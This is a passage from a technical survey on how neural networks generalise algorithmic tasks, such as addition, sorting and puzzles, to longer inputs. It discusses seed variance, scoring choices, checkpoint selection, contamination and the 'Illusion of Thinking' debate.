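Both teams also tried to reproduce index hints. Cho and colleagues wrote their own program because the original was not available. After training on up to 30 digits, their version worked up to about 50 digits and failed completely from 70 onward. McLeish and colleagues trained on up to 20 digits and got results similar to those of Zhou, Alon and colleagues at that training length. These tests are more informative than copied ratios, although a poor result could still reflect differences between the new version and the original.

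### How much the researchers build in

All of these methods give the model some knowledge of how addition works, but the amount differs considerably.

| Method | Training sizes | Largest size solved | Knowledge built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints with FIRE | 1 to 40 digits | 100 digits | Labels in the text show which digits match |
| Position coupling | 1 to 30 digits | 200 digits | Matching digits share a position number |
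| Abacus embeddings | 1 to 20 digits | 120 digits | Each digit's position within its number |
| SEAD | 16 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Training directly on the rule for each local step |

Position embeddings that help with addition may not help with other tasks. McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits. Abacus embeddings scored higher than FIRE when the numbers grew to as many as 30 digits (68.6% against 55.3%), but lower when the lists grew to as many as 30 numbers (9.7% against 21.4%). This makes sense because Abacus embeddings encode a digit's position in its number, but not the number's position in the list.

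Looped transformers build in fewer assumptions about the digits and more about the calculation. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) repeats the same layers more times for harder problems, so longer sums get more computation. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) continues this work with binary numbers written in standard order, such as 1011 + 0110 = 10001.

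SEAD, the last method in the table, comes from *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026). It is a 99-parameter network, not a language model, and it repeatedly updates each position from its immediate neighbours. After training on 16-bit numbers, it scored 100% in tests on numbers of up to a million bits. A random million-bit sum took 22 steps, while adding 1 to a number made entirely of ones took 1,000,001 because the carry had to pass through every position.

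The ratio of 62,500 is far higher than any transformer's in the table, but the task was much easier to learn. Wei trained the network directly on the correct local updates, whereas the transformers had to learn the procedure from complete sums. A column of binary addition has only eight combinations of two bits and a carry, so 16-bit numbers can cover every case. Wei also writes that earlier methods, including position coupling, generalised to only two to three times the training length, although Cho and colleagues had reported a ratio of 6.7.

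## Random seeds and scoring rules

Two research groups could use the same task, sizes and text format and still report different results if they trained different numbers of networks or scored the answers differently.

### Why the training data do not settle the rule

The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 may continue with 10, but infinitely many other continuations also fit. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, use this example to explain why training data alone cannot determine which rule a learner should pick. The choice also depends on the network's design, the training method and the initial weights. When two rules fit the training data equally well, the random initial weights may determine which one the network learns, as they did in the sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues.

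*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models can behave very differently on other data. Goo, Yun and Jung (2026) give an example in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*. They trained a small recurrent network with seven seeds to compute the sum of a sequence of numbers modulo 5, using training sequences of 1 to 40 numbers. All seven networks scored between 98% and 100% at length 40, but between 33% and 87% at length 80. Two networks that scored 98.3% and 98.4% at length 40 scored 44% and 87%, respectively, at length 80.

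The choice of test problems cannot explain such a gap. If a network's true accuracy is a and the test has N problems, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(a(1 − a) / N)

With the 1,024 sequences that Goo and colleagues used, the standard error of an accuracy score is at most 1.6 percentage points. Differences between seeds on in-distribution data are often only sampling noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes an experiment that splits a test set in half and checks whether the seeds that do well on one half also do well on the other. It concludes that nearly all the variation comes from the limited size of the test set. A seed that scored well would then be no better than the others on new data of the same kind, although it could be much better on longer inputs.

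A seed that helps with one distribution shift may hurt with another. In *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models* (2018), 50 networks of an older type, trained with different seeds, all scored above 99% on a standard test. Their scores had a standard deviation of 20.6 points on longer inputs and 13.4 points on inputs with repetition. These two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.71, so networks that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

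### Reporting the best of several runs

Suppose a share p of training runs produces a network that generalises. If a researcher trains k networks independently, the chance that at least one of them generalises is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one run in five generalises, the best of 5 runs generalises 67% of the time and the best of 10 runs 89% of the time, even though the method is the same. The 26% column below uses the rate that Gatmiry and colleagues measured for their sorting networks.

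| Runs | 2% of runs generalise | 20% | 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% | 26% |
| 5 | 10% | 67% | 78% |
| 10 | 18% | 89% | 95% |
| 30 | 45% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 150 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Delétang and colleagues reported the best run for each type of network on 15 tasks, and gave the means in an appendix. They reasonably argue that the best run is a better sign than the mean of whether a design can learn the right algorithm at all. But each task had 30 runs of a plain recurrent network (ten seeds at each of three learning rates) and 150 runs of a transformer, because the researchers also tried five positional encodings. If every run had a 2% chance of success, the transformer would appear to solve a task 95% of the time and the recurrent network 45% of the time. The chance probably varies between encodings, but the design with more runs still has an advantage.

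Their results for bucket sort, in which the network sorts a string of five different symbols, show how much the summary matters.

| Network | Best run | Mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.3% | 79.4% ± 21.9 |
| Transformer | 91.9% | 35.7% ± 23.1 |
| Recurrent network with a stack memory | 78.1% | 56.6% ± 16.2 |

The transformer ranks second by best run and third by the mean across runs. At the researchers' threshold of 90%, it solves two of the 15 tasks by best run and none by mean.

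A few failed runs are weak evidence that a method cannot work. A method that succeeds in 20% of runs has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. Altabaa and colleagues trained five networks per configuration, so some configurations that failed might have succeeded with more seeds.

### Best run, mean or share of successes

Goo and colleagues compared their baseline with a version that has an extra attention module, which looks back 40 positions and makes small corrections to each update of the network's memory. They published the score of every run, so readers can compare the two versions in several ways. These are the results at length 80.

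| Summary of seven runs | Baseline | With the extra module |
|---|---|---|
| Best run | 86.6% | 80.1% |
| Mean | 69.2% | 70.8% |
| Worst run | 33.1% | 61.5% |
| Runs above 80% | 4 | 1 |
| Runs above 60% | 5 | 7 |

The baseline ranks higher when the two versions are compared by their best run, but lower when they are compared by their worst. Counting successful runs favours the baseline if the threshold for success is 80%, but the new version if it is 60%. The means differ by only 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 6 points when runs are paired by seed, so seven seeds cannot show which mean is higher. The data better support the researchers' main claim that the module makes results less variable, since the standard deviation fell from 22.4 points to 8.3.

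The mean accuracy across runs can also be a value that almost no run produces. If half the runs score 100% and half score 0%, the mean is 50%, but no run scores close to that. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, in reversed order with index hints, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a low-accuracy group and a high-accuracy group.

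As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high. The mean and the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, though not from two layers to three. A study that trains one network at each size will usually get a result close to the most common score. It could therefore report that an ability appears suddenly at some size, even though the chance of learning it has risen only a little.

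The share of successful runs is the most direct measure of how reliable a method is, but it applies only to the settings of the experiment. Gatmiry and colleagues found that when the numbers to be sorted ranged from 1 to 64, nearly all their networks learned a rule that fails on longer lists. When the numbers ranged from 1 to 512, most learned a rule that works on longer lists.

### Scoring answers with many symbols

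Exact match counts an answer as correct only if every symbol is right. If each symbol is right with probability a and errors are independent, the score for an answer of n symbols is aⁿ.

| Accuracy per symbol | 10 symbols | 20 symbols | 100 symbols | 500 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 61% |

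A model with 99% accuracy per symbol gets 82% of 20-symbol answers and 37% of 100-symbol answers completely right. Exact-match accuracy can therefore fall steeply with length even if accuracy per symbol does not fall. This also makes tasks hard to compare, because a 90% exact-match threshold requires 90% accuracy per symbol for a one-symbol answer but about 99.96% for a 256-symbol answer.

Per-symbol accuracy does not have this problem, but it can make a useless model look moderately good. Delétang and colleagues used it, and their best transformer scored 54.3% on binary addition, where guessing gives 50%. Altabaa and colleagues used normalised accuracy, which corrects for guessing by setting the score for a constant answer to 0%. On that scale, 54.3% becomes 8.6%. The correction can also move a result below a threshold. On bucket sort, where guessing gives 20%, the best transformer's score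 falls from 91.9% to 89.9%, just below 90%.

Averaging accuracy over lengths hides where a model fails. Delétang and colleagues averaged it over lengths from 41 to 500. On a task where guessing gives 50%, a network that is perfect up to length 270 and guesses beyond that would score 75%, the same as a network that is right 75% of the time at every length, although an extension ratio is worth reporting only for the first network.

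| Score | What it measures | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Share of answers with no errors | The model solves whole problems at this size |
| Per-symbol accuracy | Share of symbols that are right | The model gets part of the answer right, if the score is above chance |
| Normalised accuracy | Improvement over a constant answer | The model learned something, on tasks with different chance levels |
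| Threshold success | Runs or sizes above a chosen score | How often the method works, or up to what size |

Small changes in per-symbol accuracy can have a large effect on exact match, so exact-match scoring might have created the two groups of runs that Zhao and colleagues found. To check, they used a score that changes smoothly, the largest loss on any token of a problem's answer. A token's loss is high if the model gave the correct token a low probability. The runs still formed two groups, so exact match alone does not explain them.

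### A study with three seeds

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (November 2026) reports both kinds of score and the results of individual seeds. In its task, five people each start with a ball of a different colour, and pairs of people then swap balls. The model has to give the colour of the ball each person holds at the end. The per-symbol score, called slot accuracy, counts each person separately, so guessing gives 20%.

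The researchers trained recurrent and ordinary transformers on 2 to 10 swaps. The recurrent models apply the same block of layers once for each swap, while the ordinary ones have a fixed number of layers. With no positional encoding (NoPE) and one token per swap, a one-layer recurrent model and a seven-layer ordinary model with about the same computation both scored 100% within the training range. On 11 to 19 swaps, the recurrent model averaged 90.6% exact match and the ordinary one 28.1%. When the researchers wrote each swap as a short sentence instead, the recurrent model without positional encoding could not learn the training range.

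The seed table covers larger recurrent models with six layers. These are the results with no positional encoding.

| Seed | Exact match, 11–19 swaps | Exact match, 20–40 | Slot accuracy, 20–40 | Exact match, 40–80 | Slot accuracy, 40–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 29.4% | 62.0% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 17.8% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 19.5% |
| 2 | 95.8% | 10.8% | 42.1% | 0.0% | 20.6% |

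All three models did well just beyond the training range, but between 20 and 40 swaps the best scored almost three times as high as the worst. Between 40 and 80 swaps, exact match was zero and slot accuracy was about 20%, no better than guessing. Exact match alone could not show that the models were guessing, because it could also be zero if they usually got four of the five colours right.

The researchers also tried an encoding whose position numbers repeat every two swaps. It averaged 27.3% exact match on 20 to 40 swaps, which they report as the strongest mean, compared with 19.3% for NoPE. But the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so three seeds are too few to establish which is better. On seed 0 alone, NoPE scored higher, at 29.4% to 23.6%.

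Three seeds are enough when the difference is large and the results are stable. For example, a wider four-layer recurrent model averaged 35.1% on 20 to 40 swaps, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, while an ordinary 12-layer transformer averaged 0.0%.

The study also shows why it is risky to convert between slot accuracy and exact match. The seven-layer ordinary transformer had a slot accuracy of 53.9% on 11 to 19 swaps. If errors in the five slots were independent, exact match would be 0.539⁵, or 4.5%, but it was 28.1%. Errors probably occurred together because a model that gives one person the wrong ball will usually get another person's ball wrong too. The test also mixes easier and harder problems, which makes errors cluster in the harder ones.

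### Choosing which version of a network to test

Researchers save versions of a network during training, called checkpoints, and must decide which one to test. Different rules for choosing a checkpoint can lead to different conclusions, even if they use only in-distribution data. Goo and colleagues tested the final checkpoint of each run, and the new version's mean at length 80 was slightly higher than the baseline's (70.8% to 69.2%). When they instead chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on separate sequences of length 40, the baseline's mean was higher (74.9% to 71.8%).

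Early stopping, a common practice, ends training when results on in-distribution validation data stop improving. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, found that this can end training far too soon. On COGS, a dataset in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas, the original baseline scored 35% on the out-of-distribution test. Switching off early stopping in the original program raised this to 65%. Three versions of their own model all scored 100% on in-distribution data but averaged 62%, 78% and 80% on the out-of-distribution test, so in-distribution accuracy could not have been used to choose among them.

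Choosing the checkpoint that does best on long inputs changes what the test measures. A researcher who picks a checkpoint by its accuracy on lists of 80 has used correctly sorted lists of 80 to select it. The score shows that a good network existed at some point during training, but someone who had only short lists would not have known which one it was. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) argues that this practice inflates scores and defeats the purpose of a test meant to simulate unknown data. It is also another form of best-of-k reporting, especially when accuracy rises and falls during training, as Cai and colleagues observed for addition.

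The same applies to other settings. In the ball-swapping study, one model's exact-match score on 20 to 40 swaps rose from 20.0% to 29.4% when the researchers ran its layers 25% more times than in training. They found this by trying several values on the test problems, and rightly did not use it to select their main results.

*OoD-Bench* (2021) describes the compromise of choosing models on validation data that match neither the training data nor the test data. For sorting, a researcher could train on lists of up to 40, choose a checkpoint on lists of 41 to 60 and test on lists of 80 or more. Csordás and colleagues similarly recommend a test set harder than the validation set. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests based on real-world data, found that choosing on separate out-of-distribution data gave similar or slightly better results than choosing on in-distribution data. The benefit could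 be larger for algorithmic tasks, where in-distribution accuracy is often 100% for every candidate. But the longer validation lists provide extra information, so the result is not comparable with one from a study that used only short lists.

### What would make two studies comparable

Every run's score at every test size is the most useful thing researchers can publish, because readers can then calculate the best score, the mean or the share of runs above any threshold. Readers also need to know the total number of runs tried (including those with other settings), how checkpoints were chosen, how many problems were in the test and what score guessing would give. For answers with several symbols, they need both exact match and per-symbol accuracy.

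A study should include enough runs to support its claim. With one success in five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends from under 1% to about 72%. For the 26 successes in 100 runs that Gatmiry and colleagues found, it is about 18% to 36%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 40% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 80 runs of each method. This is practical for small transformers but not for large ones.

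*Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2026) gives means and standard deviations over three seeds for 21 tasks, uses no early stopping and tests whether differences between methods are statistically significant, which is more than most studies report. Three seeds are still few, however. On one task, the paper's method scored 100% and a plain recurrent network 65.4%, but the difference was not significant because the recurrent network's standard deviation was 24 points. On another task, a difference too small to show at one decimal place was significant. Studies therefore need to report the size of a difference as well as its significance.

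Like Delétang and colleagues, Pert and colleagues trained on lengths 1 to 40 and tested on lengths 41 to 500. Both groups trained plain recurrent networks to decide whether the first and last symbols of a string are the same. The mean score over seeds was 100% for Delétang and colleagues and 77.4% for Pert and colleagues. The groups used different optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training, and may have differed in other details. Careful reporting of seeds makes such a disagreement visible, but finding its cause would require running both training procedures side by side.

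## Pretrained models: unseen data, reasoning length and tools

People outside the company that built a pretrained model cannot tell which list lengths, text formats or algorithms its training data included. They therefore don't know where its training range ends and cannot calculate its extension ratio, though they can still measure how accuracy changes as instances grow.

The missing information also makes it hard to explain why one task looks harder than another. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a 31-move version of one puzzle but failed an 11-move version of another. They suggest that large examples of the second puzzle are rare on the web, but they could not check this without access to the training data.

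### Resampled questions and the reasoning gap

Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data included the test questions. To check for it, they can turn a fixed question into a template and draw new values, so that a question about 3 boxes of 12 pencils becomes one about 7 boxes of 15. The share of the original score that the model loses is the reasoning gap:

reasoning gap = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on resampled questions) / accuracy on original questions

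A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a gap of 25%. The comparison is fair only if the new values are no harder than the old ones, since larger numbers alone could lower the score. Even a gap of zero is little evidence of length generalisation, because the resampled questions need the same number of steps as the originals.

Shojaee and colleagues point to a similar sign of contamination in the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Models did worse on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better. The 2024 questions may have been in the models' training data. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two contests had different questions and what is easy for people may be hard for a model.

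### Training a model or testing a deployed one

Researchers can be sure what a model has seen if they train it themselves. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) does this with puzzles used by Shojaee and colleagues. GPT-2 solved 21% to 25% of the validation puzzles and none of the out-of-distribution ones. On the validation puzzles, 80% to 92% of its failures were loops, in which it returned to an earlier position. Out of distribution, more than 91% of its failures were illegal moves. The researchers knew where the training range ended, so they could conclude that GPT-2's knowledge of which moves were legal did not extend beyond it.

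This approach uses small models. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and its failure is weak evidence about much larger models. Researchers also can't fully control what the model has seen if it was pretrained on general text before they trained it on puzzles.

The alternative is to test a deployed model on freshly generated instances. In *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) drew 10 random instances for each of 30 textbook algorithms, so that the models were less likely to have seen the instances before. They described every step of each algorithm in words and asked the models to carry out the steps. GPT-4 did this well unless the algorithm needed heavy arithmetic, but the instances were small, usually 9 or 10 items for simple algorithms and 4 or 5 for complex ones.

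Testing a model on fresh instances rules out most memorised answers, but the size, format and algorithm may all have appeared in its training data. For some puzzles, researchers cannot draw a fresh instance. The Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, has only one standard starting position for each number of disks, and many programming textbooks give its solution.

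A model can still fail on a familiar puzzle. In *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, a small model, attempted the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi without extended reasoning. It made its first illegal move at move 23 of 127, and its output marked the puzzle as finished at move 63, the number of moves required for six disks.

### Five pretrained models on the same tasks

Altabaa and colleagues also tested pretrained models on most of the tasks they had used to train small transformers. They gave GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash problems of eight sizes from 8 to 128, with 128 problems at each size. Each prompt described the task in words and included three solved examples of size 12. Most test problems were larger than these examples, but the models may have seen problems that large during training.

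The researchers switched reasoning off in the main experiment, so the models had to answer without writing out any working. They did this because the theories they were testing describe what a transformer can compute in a single pass. A task counted as passed if at least one model reached a normalised accuracy of 90% at size 128.

Only 2 of the 17 tasks passed: checking whether all bits are 1 and finding a given link in a graph. Both require the model to spot a single item in a list.

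The small transformers showed almost the opposite pattern. They succeeded at majority and lookup but could not find links without extra labels. The pretrained models differ from them in size, training data, tokenisation and later training, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. It does show that results from small transformers may not carry over to deployed models, even on the same task.

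The researchers then gave GPT-5 the same prompts with reasoning set to medium effort. It solved most versions of the tasks up to size 128, with three exceptions:

- In the bracket tasks, the model had to list every symbol that could legally come next at each point in the string. With 128 pairs of brackets, that means 257 lists, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. The researchers think this answer format probably caused the failures.
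- In binary addition, 3% to 25% of responses, depending on the layout, ran out of tokens and counted as wrong. Leaving them out would have raised accuracy at some intermediate sizes by up to 58 percentage points, though GPT-5 would still have failed the task.
- GPT-5 also failed to report reliably whether the bits at three named positions were all 1.

The same model can therefore pass or fail a task depending on whether it is allowed to write out its working. Studies that test pretrained models need to report the reasoning setting and the token limit, which do not matter for a small transformer that answers directly.

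### The puzzles in The Illusion of Thinking

In 2025, researchers disagreed about how to interpret failures in long answers. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before answering. They used four puzzles of adjustable size and checked every move with a simulator.

| Puzzle | What the model must do | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
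| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row by sliding or jumping forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is there too | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | depends on the pattern |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers compared the first two with versions that did not reason at length, using 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning versions were more accurate. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero, which the researchers called a collapse.

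The models also reasoned for longer as the puzzles grew, but unexpectedly reasoned less once accuracy was close to collapsing, even though they were mostly far below their token limits. When the prompt included a solution algorithm, they still failed at about the same puzzle size on both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models could not reliably carry out a procedure and had not learned a general way to solve such problems.

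### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment's design had caused the apparent failures. One objection was that some puzzles required answers longer than the models could output. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi needs 32,767 moves, or about 328,000 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of 10 per move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a limit of 64,000 tokens. In one replication, a model wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long.

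Lawsen also pointed out that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat have no solution, yet the scoring counted them as failures by the model.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen describes the test as preliminary because it had few trials.

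Shojaee and colleagues answered these objections in a revised version. They removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but the collapse remained. Models began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at seven or eight disks, where writing out the moves takes at most about 2,600 tokens by Lawsen's estimate. Most also failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

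Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the token limit and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. This could explain incomplete answers, but not illegal moves near the start, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255. Lawsen was right about the unsolvable puzzles and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but at moderate sizes Apple's evidence for a real failure is stronger than the evidence that output limits caused the collapse.

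### Small errors in long answers

A real failure at eight disks does not show that a model lacks the procedure, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of moves, just as it grows with the number of symbols in a long answer scored by exact match. The table applies the same formula to a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time and uses 10 tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no errors |
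|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost zero |

Accuracy falls from 77% to 1.7% between 8 and 12 disks, even though the model is equally likely to get each move right. The drop looks sudden because each extra disk doubles the length of the answer. A graph of accuracy against the number of disks therefore does not show whether a model stops following the method or makes occasional mistakes.

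Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the errors by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token. Its accuracy still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine, so sampling was not the main cause. But the most probable token can also be wrong, so small errors could still add up.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates the length of the answer from the number of disks by always using 10 disks and asking only for the first c moves. The researchers labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and the curve matched their model of how small random errors accumulate. They also found the expected curve on a dynamic-programming task, even with detailed pseudocode in the prompt. These results can be explained without assuming that reasoning suddenly breaks down, though the good fit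 does not exclude other explanations.

However, a constant error rate does not fully explain Apple's results. A model that makes its first error after 40 moves on average should complete the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it. It also made its first error after move 100 with 10 disks but before move 50 with 12, so errors probably become more frequent as disks are added.

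### Later tests of the same puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the output limit, they asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each request where the previous one ended. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so long answers were not the only problem. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They struggled from four disks, often moving back and forth without making progress.

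On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the same model succeeded with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four people. These puzzles are easy despite their size, because two pairs can repeatedly cross and send one pair back with the boat without separating an actor from their agent. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had little difficulty with three pairs and a boat for two, which most of the models Apple tested had failed. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and one model's collapse is weak evidence that another will collapse too.

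Two April 2026 studies of newer models seem to have conflicting results. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. They report that accuracy was high on simple puzzles but dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%, beyond a threshold that depended on the task. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

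*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), however, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded at planning problems and still performed well when the researchers disguised them. The number of reasoning tokens grew in proportion to the number of steps, as it would if the models worked through the steps one by one. By contrast, Shojaee and colleagues had seen reasoning get shorter on their hardest puzzles.

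Both studies can be right. The accuracy of any model that makes occasional mistakes will eventually collapse as a puzzle gets longer, so the useful result is the size at which this happens. Utsho and colleagues expected a model that reasons algorithmically to decline gradually and one that relies on rules of thumb to decline abruptly. But they also give the formula used for the table above, and under that formula a model with a small, constant error rate declines abruptly too. Stronger models have appeared since these tests and may have higher thresholds.

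More detailed tests can show what goes wrong at the threshold. *LEAD* (2026) puts the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, forbids tools, and requires the model to write every move and the resulting position. This shows whether the model chose the wrong move or chose the right one but recorded the new position wrongly. In one condition, the model gets only the current position and makes a single move, so earlier text cannot cause errors.

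### Does running code answer the same question?

Many deployed models can write and run a program, which avoids most of these errors. In an early demonstration, McLeish, Schwarzschild and Goldstein (2024, *Benchmarking ChatGPT on Algorithmic Reasoning*) wrote out the 30 CLRS problems in words and gave them to a late-2023 version of GPT-4 that could run Python. On 24 of them, it scored higher than graph networks that other researchers had trained specifically for these problems.

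The researchers note that this may not be an out-of-distribution result. The test instances were larger than those used to train the graph networks, but GPT-4 had probably seen descriptions, examples and complete programs for all of these algorithms. They also found that the scoring could penalise good solutions. On a scheduling task, GPT-4's answers were often marked wrong because it used a different algorithm from the one requested. This result and Gemini 1.5 Flash's 2024 score on CLRS-Text are now out of date, because much stronger models have replaced GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

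Comparing a model that reasons in words with one that runs Python changes both the form of the solution and what executes it. Tong, Feng and colleagues (*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, 2026) separated the two by adding a third condition, in which the model writes a program and then works out its output in text. They tested six models on 1,113 problems from 40 tasks, some taken from CLRS-30.

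| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model reasons in words | 17.21% |
| The model writes Python and works out the result in text | 17.37% |
| A computer runs the same Python | 48.84% |

Writing the solution as code made a meaningful difference only when a computer ran it. In 33.08% of cases, running the program gave the right answer and the model's own simulation of it did not, while the reverse happened in 1.61%. This is strong evidence that the models could often produce a correct procedure but not carry it out. The advantage of running code grew as problems became harder. Most of the models were small or old, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, so their accuracies do not represent the best models of 2026.

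When a model can run code, the test therefore measures whether it can choose a procedure, write it correctly and give it the right data. A correct sorting program works on 10 numbers or 10 million, so larger instances no longer test whether the model can follow a procedure without losing its place. Even with Python, these models got more than half of the problems wrong.

Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to test what the models themselves understand. They compare this to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could do it instantly. Lawsen regards a correct program as proof that the model understands the algorithm. For the Tower of Hanoi, this evidence is weak because the program is a standard textbook example that a model could have memorised. A correct program for a puzzle with newly invented rules would be stronger evidence.

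Anyone can read a sorting program and check that it works on lists of every length, whereas a model that sorts every list of 20 items correctly may still fail at 21. Letting the model run code therefore makes sense for getting correct answers, but not for studying whether the network itself has learned to sort. Scores obtained with and without running code should not be ranked together, because in the experiment by Tong and colleagues the same models gained 31 percentage points on the same problems when a computer ran their code.

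## CLRS-30: how research on graph networks came to share one test

Many researchers who train graph neural networks to carry out algorithms now report results on CLRS-30, the shared test that Veličković and colleagues released in 2022. The best average score on its larger instances has since risen from about 52% to 97.20%.

A graph neural network stores a vector for every node of a graph and updates these vectors in rounds. In each round, every node collects messages from its neighbours and applies the same learned rule to them, so a network trained on graphs of 16 nodes can also run on graphs of 64.

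### What CLRS-30 fixes

CLRS stands for Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the standard textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. Veličković and colleagues picked out 94 algorithms and data structures from the book and kept 30. They left out problems too hard to solve exactly for large inputs, because the generator has to supply correct answers. They also left out tasks whose answer is a number, which different groups had scored in different ways, and algorithms such as merge sort that need extra memory while they run. Twelve of the 30 algorithms work on graphs and four sort lists. The rest cover searching, scheduling, string matching, geometry and dynamic programming.

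The generator turns every problem into a graph. To sort 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, it creates five nodes, each with a value and its position in the list. The network answers by making each node point to the item before it in sorted order, so it never has to output a number. Here, 5 points to 4, 4 points to 3, and so on, and 1 points to itself. The trace, which the CLRS literature calls hints, records these pointers after each step of the algorithm, along with markers for the item being moved and its new place.

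The 2022 paper also fixed the data for each algorithm.

| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes per instance | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Instances | 1,000 | 32 | 32 |

Tasks with only one answer per instance, such as finding the position of the smallest number, have 2,048 test instances instead of 32, so that every task has a similar number of answers to score. The score is micro-F1, which for answers made of pointers is the share of pointers that are correct, so a partly sorted list gets partial credit. The test can measure extension ratios up to 4.

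### From 52% to 97%

The first results were much worse on the larger problems. In one baseline, MPNN, every node exchanges messages with every other. MPNN averaged 96.63% on the 16-node validation problems, according to a table in *FloydNet* by Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026), but about 51% on the 64-node test.

Even on a shared test, scores depended on how they were averaged. Veličković and colleagues reported 44.99% for MPNN and 50.84% for the best baseline, PGN, which sends messages only along links that the input or the trace marks as important. They averaged over eight classes of algorithm, so the single divide-and-conquer algorithm counted as much as all twelve graph algorithms together. Later papers average over the 30 tasks. That method gives MPNN about 51.0% and PGN about 52.3%, which cuts PGN's lead from 5.9 points to 1.3.

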